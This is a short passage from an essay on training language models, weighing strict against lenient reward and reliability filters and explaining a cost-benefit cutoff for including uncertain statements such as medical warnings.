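Defenders of strict filters can also argue that lenient filters do more damage in training, because a model can pad almost any answer, while necessary warnings are fairly rare. This argument is reasonable for a reward meant to improve biographies, but much weaker for medical advice, where one missing warning can matter more than several unnecessary sentences.

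Filtering by reliability has a similar cost. *Only Say What You Know* found that the best pass mark for a reasoning step was to have 40 to 50% of its claims supported, and that a mark of 60% discarded useful information. The paper justifies a cutoff with a simple rule, which is to include a statement if its probability of being true is at least

harm if false / (benefit if true + harm if false)

If a statement would do as much good when true as harm when false, it is worth including when it is at least 50% likely to be true. For a warning that would do nine times as much good when true as harm when false, the cutoff is 10%. But the method applies the same cutoff to every statement, so it treats a possible drug interaction like a possible date of birth.

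None of these papers tests its design on necessary warnings or false premises, so the size of the cost is unknown.
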